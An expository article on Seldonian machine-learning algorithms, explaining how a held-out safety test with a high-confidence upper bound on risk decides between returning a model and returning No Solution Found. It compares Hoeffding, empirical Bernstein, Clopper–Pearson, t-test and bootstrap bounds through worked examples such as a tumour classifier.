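# Seldonian algorithms: rejecting a solution when the upper bound on its risk exceeds a tolerance

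## What a Seldonian algorithm promises

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine-learning algorithm that limits how often it may return a harmful result. The user defines a harm, sets the largest amount of it they will accept, and chooses the highest probability with which the algorithm may return a model that exceeds that amount. The algorithm looks for a model that performs well and returns it only if the data show, at the chosen level of confidence, that its harm is within the accepted amount. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea its standard form.

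### What ordinary machine learning leaves open

Most learning algorithms share one goal. There is a set Θ of possible solutions, where a solution θ is whatever the algorithm returns: a regression line, a classifier, or a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation). An objective function f scores every solution, and the algorithm looks for

θ* ∈ arg max_{θ ∈ Θ} f(θ).

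Nobody knows f(θ) exactly, because it is an average over future cases. In regression, for example, f might be the negative of the mean squared error over all future cases. The algorithm has only m past cases, so it maximizes an estimate of f, the negative of the mean squared error on those m cases. This procedure includes no measure of harm and does not limit the probability of returning a harmful θ.

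Thomas and colleagues illustrate the gap with plain least-squares regression. An employer predicts applicants' aptitude from a résumé-quality score, which equals aptitude plus random noise. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The groups are equally large, the records are accurate, and the fitted line ignores group. The researchers drew 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants each, fitted a line to each, and subtracted the mean prediction error for group B from that for group A. The average difference was −0.67, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3.

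More data would not help, because the unfairness is a by-product of minimizing squared error. With unlimited data, the best line is ŷ = (2/3)x, which predicts 2/3 on average for group A and −2/3 for group B, so it underrates group A by a third of a point and overrates group B by the same amount. Something similar happened when the researchers predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard algorithms overrated men and underrated women. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the research group's own overview, puts the gap at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

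A user could try to repair this by removing the harmful solutions from Θ, but that requires knowing which ones they are. The user could instead subtract λ times the harm from the objective, but would then have to choose λ. In the résumé example, holding the average gap to 0.1 required a λ of about 4.9, and finding that value took far more data than a user would normally have.

### The Seldonian optimization problem

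The alternative is to place the requirement on the algorithm instead of on the solution. Thomas and colleagues write the designer's task as

arg max_{a ∈ 𝒜} f(a), subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each i = 1, …, n.

Here a is a learning algorithm, a function that takes a dataset and returns a solution, and 𝒜 is the set of algorithms under consideration. D is the whole training dataset, and a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns for it. The objective f now scores algorithms, for instance by the expected accuracy of the solutions they return. Each of the n constraints has a failure probability δᵢ and a constraint function gᵢ, which assigns every solution a number that is zero or less if the solution is acceptable and above zero if it is not.

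In the usual case g is risk minus tolerance:

g(θ) = risk(θ) − τ.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues use this form for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), with the expected harmfulness of the responses as the risk. In the résumé example, the risk is the absolute gap between the two groups' mean errors. The tolerance can also be based on current practice. When a new policy would replace an old one, Thomas and colleagues define the risk as the expected harm under the new policy minus that under the old, so an acceptable policy is one that does not increase expected harm.

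The user does not need to know g(θ) for any particular θ. They only need to recognize the harm when it occurs, for example by marking the stretches of a patient's record in which blood sugar fell too low. The algorithm, and so its designer, must work out which solutions cause the harm. The authors regard this shift as the main practical gain, since many people who apply machine learning are experts in medicine or education rather than statistics.

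The dataset D is the only source of randomness in the constraint. A fixed solution θ either satisfies g(θ) ≤ 0 or does not, so the probability that it is acceptable is 0 or 1, and a constraint on that probability would only require the user to know the acceptable solutions in advance. The probability in the constraint is taken over the datasets that could have been drawn, with other applicants or other patients in them, because a different D can lead to a different solution a(D). If the algorithm also draws random numbers, the definition counts them as part of D. If someone drew a great many complete datasets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most roughly 100δ% of the runs would return an unacceptable solution.

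The Seldonian constraint applies to the one solution that the algorithm finally returns. Thomas and colleagues reject the alternative of letting the algorithm choose freely among all solutions that the data support with confidence 1 − δ. Each unacceptable solution may have a chance of up to δ of looking acceptable by luck, so an algorithm that searches through many solutions is more likely to find one that does. The probability of returning an unacceptable solution can then be as large as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of solutions. With δ at 5%, this figure reaches 1 with only twenty solutions.

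The guarantee applies to each constraint separately, so two constraints that are each allowed a 5% chance of failure can leave up to a 10% chance that at least one fails. For users who need both to hold together, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) suggests merging them into a single g that equals 0 when both are satisfied and 1 otherwise. Setting δ to zero is rarely an option because, as UMass Amherst explains, an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all.

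### The tolerance and the failure probability

Suppose a clinic wants a policy for insulin doses, and the harm is a dose that leads to dangerously low blood sugar. The clinic sets both τ and δ at 5%. τ limits the policy's risk of causing that harm, while δ limits the probability that the algorithm returns a policy whose risk exceeds τ.

The tolerance τ is the highest harm rate that an acceptable policy may have. With τ at 5%, a policy may lead to low blood sugar after as many as 5 doses in 100, indefinitely, without violating the guarantee. The failure probability δ limits how often the learning procedure returns an unacceptable policy. With δ at 5%, at most 5% of the datasets that the clinic might have collected would lead the algorithm to return a policy whose harm rate is above 5%. A clinic with one of those datasets would be using an unacceptable policy every day, and the constraint does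 not limit how far above 5% the harm rate could be. Lowering τ to 1% changes which policies are acceptable. Lowering δ to 1% does not change that, but the algorithm then needs stronger evidence that a policy is acceptable before returning it.

Thomas and colleagues distinguish the limit on a solution's risk from δ using the example of a tumour classifier that is acceptable only if the probability of calling a malignant tumour benign is at most 0.1%. That 0.1% is part of g, and δ is chosen separately. The 2017 preprint makes the same distinction by comparing Seldonian algorithms with chance-constrained programming, an older technique that limits the probability that a given solution causes harm. That technique typically requires the user to know the distribution of the cases the solution will meet. A Seldonian algorithm has to work from data, so it also needs δ to limit the probability that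 misleading data lead it to return an unacceptable solution.

Other fields use similar pairs of numbers. *SMC-ES* (2026), on the automated design of control policies, aims for confidence of at least 1 − δ that the probability of a safety violation, or of a reward below a declared minimum, is at most ε. Some methods use a single number instead. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the expected loss below a tolerance α, averaged over both the calibration data and the new case. A 5% guarantee of that kind allows a procedure that returns a policy with 10% risk on half of all datasets and a harmless one on the other half, but a Seldonian constraint with τ and δ both at 5% does not.

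A Seldonian algorithm normally accepts or rejects a whole solution. An acceptable policy can still choose a harmful action occasionally, and rejecting a policy discards its good actions along with its bad ones. Only some related methods, such as SafeOpt, judge actions one at a time. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) says that SafeOpt tries only inputs that are safe with high probability.

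### No Solution Found

Sometimes no model can meet the requirement. The dataset may be too small for the confidence that the user wants, or the request may be impossible. In the résumé example, no single line keeps both the groups' mean predictions and their mean errors close together. Thomas and colleagues therefore add one more element to Θ, No Solution Found (NSF), and assume that g(NSF) ≤ 0, so that returning it counts as acceptable. Without this assumption an algorithm with too little data could break the constraint whatever it returned, and for some problems there would be no Seldonian algorithm at all. (The 2017 preprint prints g(NSF) > 0. This must be a slip, since it would turn every NSF into a violation.)

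The assumption is reasonable when an existing solution, such as a physician's current dosing rule, can stay in use. Chittepu and colleagues set g(NSF) = 0 and leave the next step to the practitioner, who may go back to the base model. NSF means only that the algorithm has not replaced the existing solution, which may still exceed the tolerance. Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not be viable when a new decision has to be made and there is nothing to fall back on.

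An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF (No Solution Found) satisfies every constraint, so it is trivially Seldonian. The objective f is meant to give such an algorithm a low score. But finding the algorithm with the best score is generally intractable, so the name "Seldonian" applies to any algorithm that satisfies all the constraints, whatever its score on f.

Under the constraint, the algorithm may return an unacceptable solution on at most a fraction δ of all datasets. Because the algorithm can return NSF, the fraction of returned solutions that are unacceptable can exceed δ. If δ is 5% and the algorithm returns a solution on only 10% of datasets, up to half of those solutions could be unacceptable without violating the constraint.

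### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

Most Seldonian algorithms so far have three parts. The first splits the data in two. The second uses one portion to pick a candidate, a single solution that seems likely to score well on the objective and pass the safety test. The third is the safety test, which uses the other portion to compute a high-confidence upper bound on g for the candidate, meaning one that is at least as large as the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise it returns NSF. The guarantee comes from the safety test and holds however the second part picks the candidate, as the next section proves.

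The strength of the guarantee depends on the bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, holds for any distribution within a known range, so an algorithm that relies on it can be fully Seldonian. Student's t-test gives a tighter bound but assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is usually only approximately true for real data. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on such "reasonable but false assumptions". Its failure probability is less than or approximately equal to δ. They also warn designers against calling such an algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it is only for problems that satisfy the assumption, when the real problems will not.

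Quasi-Seldonian algorithms can need much less data. In the résumé example, with a tolerance of 0.1 and δ at 5%, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time. The version with the t-test needed around 10,000, and its measured failure rate still stayed below 5%. The algorithms that the researchers ran on the student grades were also quasi-Seldonian, and they kept the gap between men and women within 0.05 points and never returned NSF. The main version of Chittepu and colleagues' language-model method is quasi-Seldonian too, because its safety test is a t-test.

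### Origin, name and stated limits

This line of research began in 2015, when Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published algorithms for high-confidence policy improvement. Those algorithms replaced a policy only when the data showed with high probability that the new one would earn more reward. In later terms, they were Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian algorithms that always defined harm as a fall in the primary objective. The general framework, in which the user defines harm, appeared in the 2017 preprint and then in *Science* in November 2019, with experiments on fairness and insulin dosing. The dosing experiments used a simulator of human metabolism, and Stanford News reported at the time that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people.

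Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who predicts the course of a civilization statistically. Asimov's fiction also has three absolute laws meant to keep robots from harming people. Thomas and colleagues interpret the laws as failing because they don't account for probability, and suggest that Seldon's problem would have required probabilistic constraints like theirs.

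The Seldonian framework does not give machines morality or human-like values, and it does not prevent harms that the user never considered. It constrains only g, the user's measure of undesirable behavior. If an employer limits only the gap in mean prediction errors between two groups, the algorithm may satisfy that limit and still return a model with a wide gap in mean predictions.

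## How the safety test enforces the promise

The safety test ensures that the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution on at most a fraction δ of all datasets. The proof takes only a few lines and requires the test data to be independent. This guarantee does not imply that a returned solution is acceptable with probability 1 − δ.

### The test, step by step

UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the research group, sets out the usual procedure:

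1. The algorithm divides the dataset D into D₁ and D₂ and puts D₂ aside.
2. Using D₁ alone, it picks the candidate θ_c. The candidate does not change after this point.
3. It applies θ_c to D₂ and computes an estimate of g(θ_c) from each held-out point. A single estimate may be far off, but each one is unbiased, which means that its expected value is exactly g(θ_c).
4. It combines the estimates into a bound U that is at least as large as g(θ_c) with probability at least 1 − δ.
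5. If U ≤ 0, it returns θ_c. Otherwise it returns NSF.

Suppose a hospital will accept a tumour classifier only if it misses at most 5% of malignant tumours, and D₂ contains 1,000 of them. Each miss counts as 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and each correct answer as 0 − 0.05 = −0.05, so their average is the observed miss rate minus the tolerance. A candidate that misses 30 tumours averages −0.02. With δ at 5%, a bound from Student's t-test adds a margin of about 0.009, so U is about −0.011 and the algorithm returns the candidate. A candidate that misses 45 has an observed miss rate of 4.5%, which is still below the tolerance, but its margin of about 0.011 raises U to about +0.006, so the algorithm returns NSF. A classifier with a true miss rate slightly above 5% could easily have missed only 45 tumours by luck.

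A single estimate can require more than one row of data. In the résumé example, the constraint concerns the difference between two groups, so Thomas and colleagues pair each held-out applicant from group A with one from group B and subtract the second applicant's prediction error from the first's. If D₂ holds 500 applicants from one group and 300 from the other, this yields only 300 estimates. When the solution is a policy, the recorded outcomes usually come from a different policy, so the algorithm has to reweight them by importance sampling before using them as estimates.

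The estimates of g must also include the tolerance, τ. For language models, Chittepu and colleagues generate a response to each held-out prompt and score its harmfulness with a trained cost model. Their printed algorithm passes these raw scores to the test without subtracting τ, so it matches their definition of g only when τ is 0. Some of their experiments use negative tolerances such as −4. With τ at −4, the printed test could accept a model with an average cost of −1, for which g is 3. Subtracting τ from every score fixes the error.

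### The proof

For any given D₁, once the algorithm has picked θ_c from it, g(θ_c) is a fixed but unknown number, and only D₂ is still random.

If g(θ_c) ≤ 0, the candidate is acceptable. The algorithm then returns either the candidate or No Solution Found (NSF), which also counts as acceptable, so in this case it cannot return an unacceptable result.

If g(θ_c) > 0, the algorithm fails only when it returns the candidate, which requires U ≤ 0. In that case g(θ_c) exceeds its upper bound U, which happens with probability at most δ by the definition of U.

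The probability of failure is therefore at most δ for every possible D₁, and so it is at most δ on average over all of them. In symbols,

Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) = Pr(g(θ_c) > 0 and U ≤ 0) ≤ Pr(g(θ_c) > U) ≤ δ.

Chittepu and colleagues use this argument for their language-model method and note that any other valid upper bound could replace their t-test.

The proof does not depend on how the algorithm found θ_c. The candidate could come from a careful search, a random guess or a person who wanted the hospital to adopt a bad classifier, and the probability of returning an unacceptable solution would still be at most δ. A poor method of choosing candidates only leads to more NSFs and less useful solutions. This helps in practice because the designer's proof only has to cover the bound, even when the search involves a neural network or an optimizer that nobody can analyze mathematically.

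The proof still holds if a hospital submits a vendor's classifier to the safety test as the candidate, provided that the vendor never used D₂. The test can only accept or reject the classifier, and cannot adjust one that fails. Prinster and colleagues write that a Seldonian algorithm "cannot regulate an existing solution trained by some third-party algorithm", which is right only in this narrower sense.

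### Why the test data must be fresh

The proof requires that D₂ had no influence on the choice of θ_c. An estimate that is unbiased for a solution fixed in advance becomes biased when the solution is chosen because it did well on the same data.

Suppose a hospital has 100 classifiers that each miss 10% of malignant tumours, independently of one another. It runs them all on the same 200 malignant tumours and keeps the one with the fewest misses. That classifier will typically have missed about 10, an observed rate of 5%, but its true rate is still 10%, so it would miss about 20 of another 200. The observed rate is too low because the same tumours were used both to choose the classifier and to measure its miss rate.

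Candidate selection may still use some facts about the test. In the sample code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, the routine that picks the candidate receives the number of points in the held-out set, D₂, so that it can predict how wide the margin will be. This doesn't invalidate the test, because the number of points gives no information about which solutions happen to score well on them.

The result of a test, however, reveals something about D₂. If a developer gets NSF, adjusts the candidate and tests it again on the same data, the second candidate depends on D₂ and the proof no longer covers it. Using new data for each attempt would restore the bound of δ on each run, but not on the whole series.

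D₂ must also represent the population over which g is defined. The sample code puts the first 40% of the rows in D₁ and the rest in D₂ without shuffling, which is fine if the rows are already in random order. If they were sorted by date or hospital, the safety test would use a different mix of patients from the one the constraint covers.

### Testing many solutions

Testing a single candidate can seem wasteful. The algorithm could instead compute a bound for every solution in Θ, keep all those with a bound of zero or less, and return the one that scores best on the objective. This is the design that Thomas and colleagues reject. They write it as the constraint

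B(θ ∈ S | D) ≥ 1 − δ,

where S is the set of acceptable solutions and B is the algorithm's degree of belief, given the data, that θ belongs to it.

A minor objection is that the set of permitted solutions would change with the dataset, while the designer's goal presumably would not. The serious objection is that small chances of error add up over many tests, which is known as the multiple comparisons problem. Suppose Θ contains 100 unacceptable solutions and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent test. The probability that all 100 fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the probability that at least one passes is about 99.4%.

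Tests on the same dataset are usually not independent, so the probability that at least one unsafe solution passes depends on how the errors overlap. If all 100 solutions passed on the same misleading datasets, that probability would stay at 5%. It is highest, at min{1, δ|Θ|}, when the errors occur on different datasets. For a straight line, whose slope and intercept can take infinitely many values, this worst case equals 1 for any positive δ.

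The last step of this design, which returns the best-scoring solution among those that pass, can make the problem worse. When the objective conflicts with the constraint, as accuracy does with equal mean errors in the résumé example, an unacceptable solution that passes by luck may well score higher than the acceptable ones, and the algorithm will then return it.

One fix is to test a single candidate chosen using separate data. The number of solutions the algorithm considered using D₁ does not matter, because only one of them is tested on D₂.

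The other cure is to test l candidates on the same data but to allow each test a failure probability of only δ/l. This relies on the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, which says that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. At most l of the candidates are unacceptable, and each passes with probability at most δ/l, so the probability that any unacceptable candidate passes is at most

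l × δ/l = δ,

however the errors overlap. The algorithm may then return whichever passing candidate it likes, and it may even use the same data to choose among them.

Thomas and colleagues took this second route in their insulin experiments. They fixed 27 alternatives to the current dosing policy in advance, so they did not need to hold back any data for choosing a candidate. They needed 28 bounds, one for each alternative and one for the current policy, because the current policy's rate of low blood sugar was also uncertain. Splitting a δ of 5% equally among the bounds allowed each one about a 0.18% chance of being wrong. The algorithm discarded every alternative that failed the safety test and returned the remaining one with the best predicted reward.

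With Hoeffding's inequality, the amount of data the stricter tests need for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so 28 bounds need about 2.1 times as much data as one. But the number of candidates must be finite, and the candidates must not depend on the test data. A designer could combine the two methods by using D₁ to pick a handful of candidates and testing each of them on D₂ at δ/l. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether this works better in practice than testing one. They also mention the reusable holdout, a technique for using the same held-out data repeatedly while limiting how much each answer reveals.

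### Several constraints at once

With several constraints, the test computes an upper bound for each and returns the candidate only if all the bounds are zero or less. UMass Amherst's sample code does this in a short loop that stops with a failure at the first bound above zero.

If two constraints are each allowed a 5% failure probability, the definition allows a total failure probability of up to 10%, but an algorithm that tests a single candidate against every constraint keeps the total to at most 5%. A candidate that violates the first constraint can be returned only if it passes the test for that constraint, which happens with probability at most δ₁, the failure probability allowed for that constraint. Likewise, a candidate that violates the second constraint is returned with probability at most δ₂. Since the algorithm has only one candidate, the probability that it returns a solution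 that violates either constraint is at most the larger of δ₁ and δ₂.

The same reasoning applies when the user has merged several requirements into a single g that equals either 0 or 1. The algorithm can test each requirement separately, then set U to 0 if the candidate passes every test and to 1 otherwise.

Thomas and colleagues are more cautious than necessary in the résumé example. To check that the absolute gap between the groups' mean errors is within the tolerance, they test separately whether the gap is too high or too low, and allow each test a failure probability of δ/2. The guarantee holds, but each test could use the full δ. A gap cannot be too high and too low at once, so an unacceptable candidate is accepted only if the one test that should reject it wrongly passes it. At a δ of 5%, the halving raises the amount of data that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a given margin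 by about 23%.

A Seldonian algorithm must divide δ when a single constraint combines several unknown quantities. The classification algorithm of Thomas and colleagues lets the user type a formula for g, such as one that compares the false positive rates of two groups. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each rate and uses the intervals to calculate U, the upper bound on g. An error in either interval can make U too low, so the intervals' failure probabilities must add up to no more than δ.

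### How many returned solutions are unacceptable

The proof bounds the probability that the candidate is unacceptable and the algorithm returns it. This bound does not apply to the probability that a solution is unacceptable given that the algorithm has returned it, which can be much higher when most candidates are bad.

Suppose δ is 5% and a clinic could have drawn any of 1,000 equally likely datasets. On 990 of them the algorithm picks an unacceptable candidate, and 5% of these candidates pass the test. On the other 10 it picks an acceptable candidate, and 8 of those pass.

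| Candidate | Datasets | Returned | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 990 | about 50 | about 940 |
| Acceptable | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 58 | about 942 |

The algorithm returns an unacceptable solution on about 50 of the 1,000 datasets, or 5%, so the guarantee holds. But it returns only about 58 solutions, and about 86% of them are unacceptable. A solution that a clinic receives is therefore only about 14% likely to be acceptable, not 95%.

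The general relation is

Pr(unacceptable | returned) = Pr(unacceptable and returned) / Pr(returned) ≤ δ / Pr(returned).

If the algorithm returns a solution on 90% of datasets, at most 5.6% of the returned solutions can be unacceptable. If it returns one on 6% of datasets, the limit is 83%. Below 5%, the formula gives no limit.

The clinic example is close to the worst case. An unacceptable candidate has a 5% chance of passing only if its risk is barely above the tolerance and the bound is no wider than necessary. With a t-test on a large sample, a candidate passes only about 0.4% of the time if its g is one standard error above zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the average. Most of the clinic's returned solutions would be unacceptable only if nearly all of its candidates were unacceptable and a great many had risks barely above the tolerance. This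 could happen if the search maximizes reward within what the constraint seems to allow, because it then tends to settle on solutions close to the limit.

Published descriptions of the guarantee sometimes blur the distinction. UMass Amherst's tutorial says that if the upper bound is zero or less, then g is zero or less with high probability, which sounds like a statement about solutions that have passed. Near the end of their proof, Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the candidate itself is acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ. That does not follow, since a bad search could produce an unacceptable candidate every time. Their theorem does not need this conclusion, because it concerns the algorithm's output, which is NSF whenever the test fails. Prinster and colleagues say the guarantee is about "the deployed policy", which is accurate only if the deployed policy can be the old one,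 kept after an NSF, and that old policy counts as acceptable.

A user would need to know how often the search produces acceptable candidates to work out how likely a particular returned solution is to be acceptable. The framework does not require this number, and Thomas and colleagues mention a Bayesian version, which could use it, only as a possible extension.

Experiments can directly estimate the share of returned solutions that are unacceptable. Thomas and colleagues ran their classification algorithms on 250 resampled training sets at each sample size. They reported how often each algorithm returned a solution (the solution rate) and how often it returned one that violated the constraint (the failure rate). The share is the failure rate divided by the solution rate.

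A user with a single real dataset cannot observe the solution rate or the failure rate. The documentation of the Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for building these algorithms, suggests bootstrap resampling: drawing many artificial datasets from the real one and running the algorithm on each. This gives a usable estimate of the solution rate. The failure rate is harder to estimate because the user has to treat the original dataset as the whole population, and any misleading pattern in it will also appear in the resampled datasets.

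## How an upper bound on risk is computed from a sample

The guarantee holds with any valid upper bound, but the choice of bound determines how much evidence a candidate needs to pass, so two bounds computed from the same data can lead to opposite decisions. Some popular bounds are only approximately valid, and when a harm is rare, they can allow unacceptable solutions to pass with probability far above δ.

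Suppose τ and δ are both 5%, and the hospital's tumour classifier misses 20 of 1,000 held-out malignant tumours. The observed miss rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher. Let X₁, …, X_m be the harm in each of m independent held-out cases, and let X̄ be their average. Here Xᵢ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so X̄ is 0.02. Each method below computes an upper bound on the risk from these values, and the classifier passes if the bound is at most τ. This is the same safety test as before, because U is the bound minus τ.

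### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, gives the bound

X̄ + b√(ln(1/δ) / (2m)),

where b is the width of the range that contains every possible value of X. For a yes/no harm, b is 1. With 1,000 tumours and δ at 5%, the margin is √(2.996/2,000), or 3.9 percentage points. The bound is therefore 5.9%, and the algorithm returns NSF.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the cases are independent and that the range is known, but it gives a wide margin. The margin is 3.9 points whether the classifier misses 2% of tumours or 50%, although the average of 1,000 results fluctuates much less in the first case. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) notes that Hoeffding intervals stay wide even when the variance is very low. With this margin, the classifier could miss at most 11 of the 1,000 tumours and still pass. Halving the margin takes four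 times as much data.

The value b must be the range of the quantity being averaged. In the résumé example, this quantity is the difference between two applicants' prediction errors, which can span twice the range of a single error. In their printed regression algorithm, Thomas and colleagues describe b as the range of a single error and use it in the inequality unchanged. Anyone who follows that description literally gets a margin half as wide as the inequality requires.

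Computing a useful upper bound on risk requires some limit on the possible harm. Suppose a solution causes a loss of 1 million once in 100,000 uses and no loss otherwise. Its expected loss is 10 per use, but 99% of tests with 1,000 uses would record no loss. Bahadur and Savage showed that useful guaranteed confidence intervals are impossible when the possible distributions are too unrestricted. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) avoids this problem with the usual assumption that the values lie in a known finite range.

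### Using the variance

Bennett's inequality gives a narrower margin when the variance σ² is small. For harms between 0 and 1, the margin is

√(2σ² ln(1/δ) / m) + ln(1/δ) / (3m).

But nobody knows σ², and replacing it with the sample variance s² does not always give a valid bound, because an unlucky sample can understate the variance as well as the mean. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, solved this by computing an upper bound on the standard deviation as well. They allow a failure probability of δ/2 for that bound and δ/2 for Bennett's inequality, and arrive at the empirical Bernstein bound:

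X̄ + √(2s² ln(2/δ) / m) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)).

The factor 7/3 in the last term is the sum of 1/3 from Bennett's inequality and 2 from the uncertainty about the standard deviation. The last term is multiplied by b when the harms have a range of width b.

In the tumour example, the two terms add 1.2 and 0.9 percentage points, so the upper bound is 4.1% and the classifier passes. It would still have passed if it had missed 27 tumours, but not 28. This bound loses its advantage over Hoeffding's inequality when the variance is high or the sample is small. With 1,000 tumours, Hoeffding's inequality gives the smaller upper bound once the observed miss rate exceeds about 14%. With 50 tumours, the second term alone adds 17.6 points, more than Hoeffding's entire margin of 17.3.

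### The exact bound for yes/no harms

When each case either causes the harm or does not, and each does so with the same probability p, the number of harms follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses that distribution directly. If the test produced K harms, the bound is the value of p that solves

Pr(K or fewer harms in m cases) = δ.

If a classifier makes 20 misses in a sample of 1,000, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 2.9%. If the true miss rate were any higher, a sample of this size would contain 20 or fewer misses less than 5% of the time. The classifier passes because the bound is within the tolerance, and it would still have passed with 38 misses.

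The bound is slightly conservative because the number of misses must be a whole number. A classifier with a true miss rate just above 5% has about a 4.4% chance of 38 or fewer misses and about a 6% chance of 39 or fewer, so no cutoff makes this chance exactly 5%. Voráček and Orabona (2025) call Clopper–Pearson the best deterministic interval for such data in *STaR-Bets*. A randomized version removes the remaining conservatism, but the decision can depend on a random draw.

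### Student's t and the bootstrap

The bound from Student's t-test is

X̄ + t·s/√m,

where s is the sample standard deviation and t comes from a table. For 1,000 cases and δ at 5%, t is about 1.65. The bound is 2.7%, and the classifier passes.

The bootstrap gets a similar answer by simulation. The simplest version draws 1,000 results at random from the 1,000 recorded ones, with replacement, and computes their average. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the 95th percentile of the averages, which here is about 2.8%.

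The t-test assumes that X̄ is normally distributed, and the bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the population. Both assumptions are only approximately true, but the error is small in this example. The t-test accepts a classifier with up to 39 misses, so one with a true miss rate just above 5% passes about 6% of the time instead of 5%.

The error can be much larger when most cases cause little harm and a few cause a lot. A small sample may then contain none of the bad cases, which makes both X̄ and s too low. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) simulates 95% upper bounds on three distributions. On two of them, one uniform and one with a long upper tail, the t-test failed more than 5% of the time on small samples. The paper also gives an example in which the distribution of the average is still visibly skewed after 80 observations.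 *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that intervals based on the normal approximation are usually far too narrow on small language-model benchmarks, although they work well with thousands of examples.

### Rare harms

Suppose now that the hospital tolerates a miss rate of only 0.1%, and that the classifier misses nothing in the test. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of m results without a miss would be (1 − p)^m. The exact bound is therefore within the tolerance only if

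0.999^m ≤ 0.05,

which takes 2,995 tumours. As a rule of thumb, a test without a single harm needs about 3/τ cases at 95% confidence. The empirical Bernstein bound needs about 8,600 tumours, and Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1.5 million.

Even the exact bound requires 2,995 tumours if the classifier misses none, about 4,700 if it misses one, and about 6,300 if it misses two. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the tolerance, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tumours without a miss. Raising the confidence takes fewer extra tumours than lowering the tolerance. With no misses, lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the requirement to 4,603, while lowering τ tenfold multiplies the requirement by about ten with the exact bound and by a hundred with Hoeffding's.

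The t-test fails badly here. If a sample of two or more cases contains no misses, X̄ and s are both zero, so the bound is zero. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1%, ten times the tolerance, has no misses in 50 tumours about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and each time it passes a test that was supposed to accept an unacceptable candidate at most 5% of the time. The bootstrap has the same flaw, because resampling a list of zeros produces only zeros. The exact bound after 50 tumours with no misses is 5.8%, which is above the tolerance, so it rejects the classifier.

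More data corrects this only slowly. With 3,000 tumours, the t-test still accepts a classifier that missed one, because the bound is 0.09%, below the 0.1% tolerance. A classifier with a true miss rate just above 0.1% has about a 20% chance of missing at most one tumour and being accepted. UMass Amherst's tutorial calls the normality assumption reasonable if m is large enough, but for a rare harm the expected number of harms matters more than m. A classifier whose miss rate equals τ misses about 50 of 1,000 tumours when τ is 5%, but only about 3 of 3,000 when τ is 0.1%.

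Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds on practical grounds. Bounds that hold for every distribution tend to be so conservative that, for some problems, any fully Seldonian algorithm would need an impractical amount of data. Scientists also routinely use approximate methods such as t-tests and the bootstrap, even in high-risk medical research. Thomas and colleagues expect designers who use approximate bounds to state their assumptions clearly and to keep the failure probability close to δ on most problems.

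This defence is fair at moderate harm rates, where the t-test's failure probability might be 6% instead of 5%, but it is much weaker for rare harms. For yes/no harms, we also have little reason to accept the approximation, since the exact bound is almost as permissive, allowing 38 misses in the tumour example where the t-test allows 39. The defence matters most for harms that come in degrees, such as a severity score, because the exact bound relies on the binomial distribution, which does not describe them.

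### Tighter bounds for graded harms

In 1969 T. W. Anderson proposed a bound that uses the whole distribution of scores. With 1,000 scores and δ at 5%, there is 95% confidence that the true share of outcomes at or below any given score is at most 3.9 percentage points lower than the observed share, for all scores at once. The worst distribution within this limit is the observed one with the least harmful 3.9% of outcomes moved to the maximum possible score. Its average is the upper bound.

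Anderson's bound is never looser than Hoeffding's when δ is at most 50%. But if at least 3.9% of the observed scores are zero, moving that 3.9% to the maximum adds the full 3.9 points, so Anderson's bound is almost no tighter than Hoeffding's. In the tumour example, the bound is again about 5.9%.

Phan and colleagues found a family of bounds that can improve on Anderson's and proved that each is valid for every distribution on a known range. The designer chooses a score that ranks all possible samples, for example by their average. The algorithm then draws m random numbers between 0 and 1, which stand for the unknown positions of the observations within the true distribution. Among all samples that rank no higher than the observed one, it finds the largest average harm compatible with those positions. It repeats the draw and the search thousands of times and takes the 95th percentile of the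 resulting averages as the upper bound.

With a suitable T, this bound is never looser than Anderson's. For yes/no data, with samples ranked by their average, it equals the Clopper–Pearson bound. Phan and colleagues needed a few seconds to compute it for 50 observations, but Voráček and Orabona say it does not scale well to large samples.

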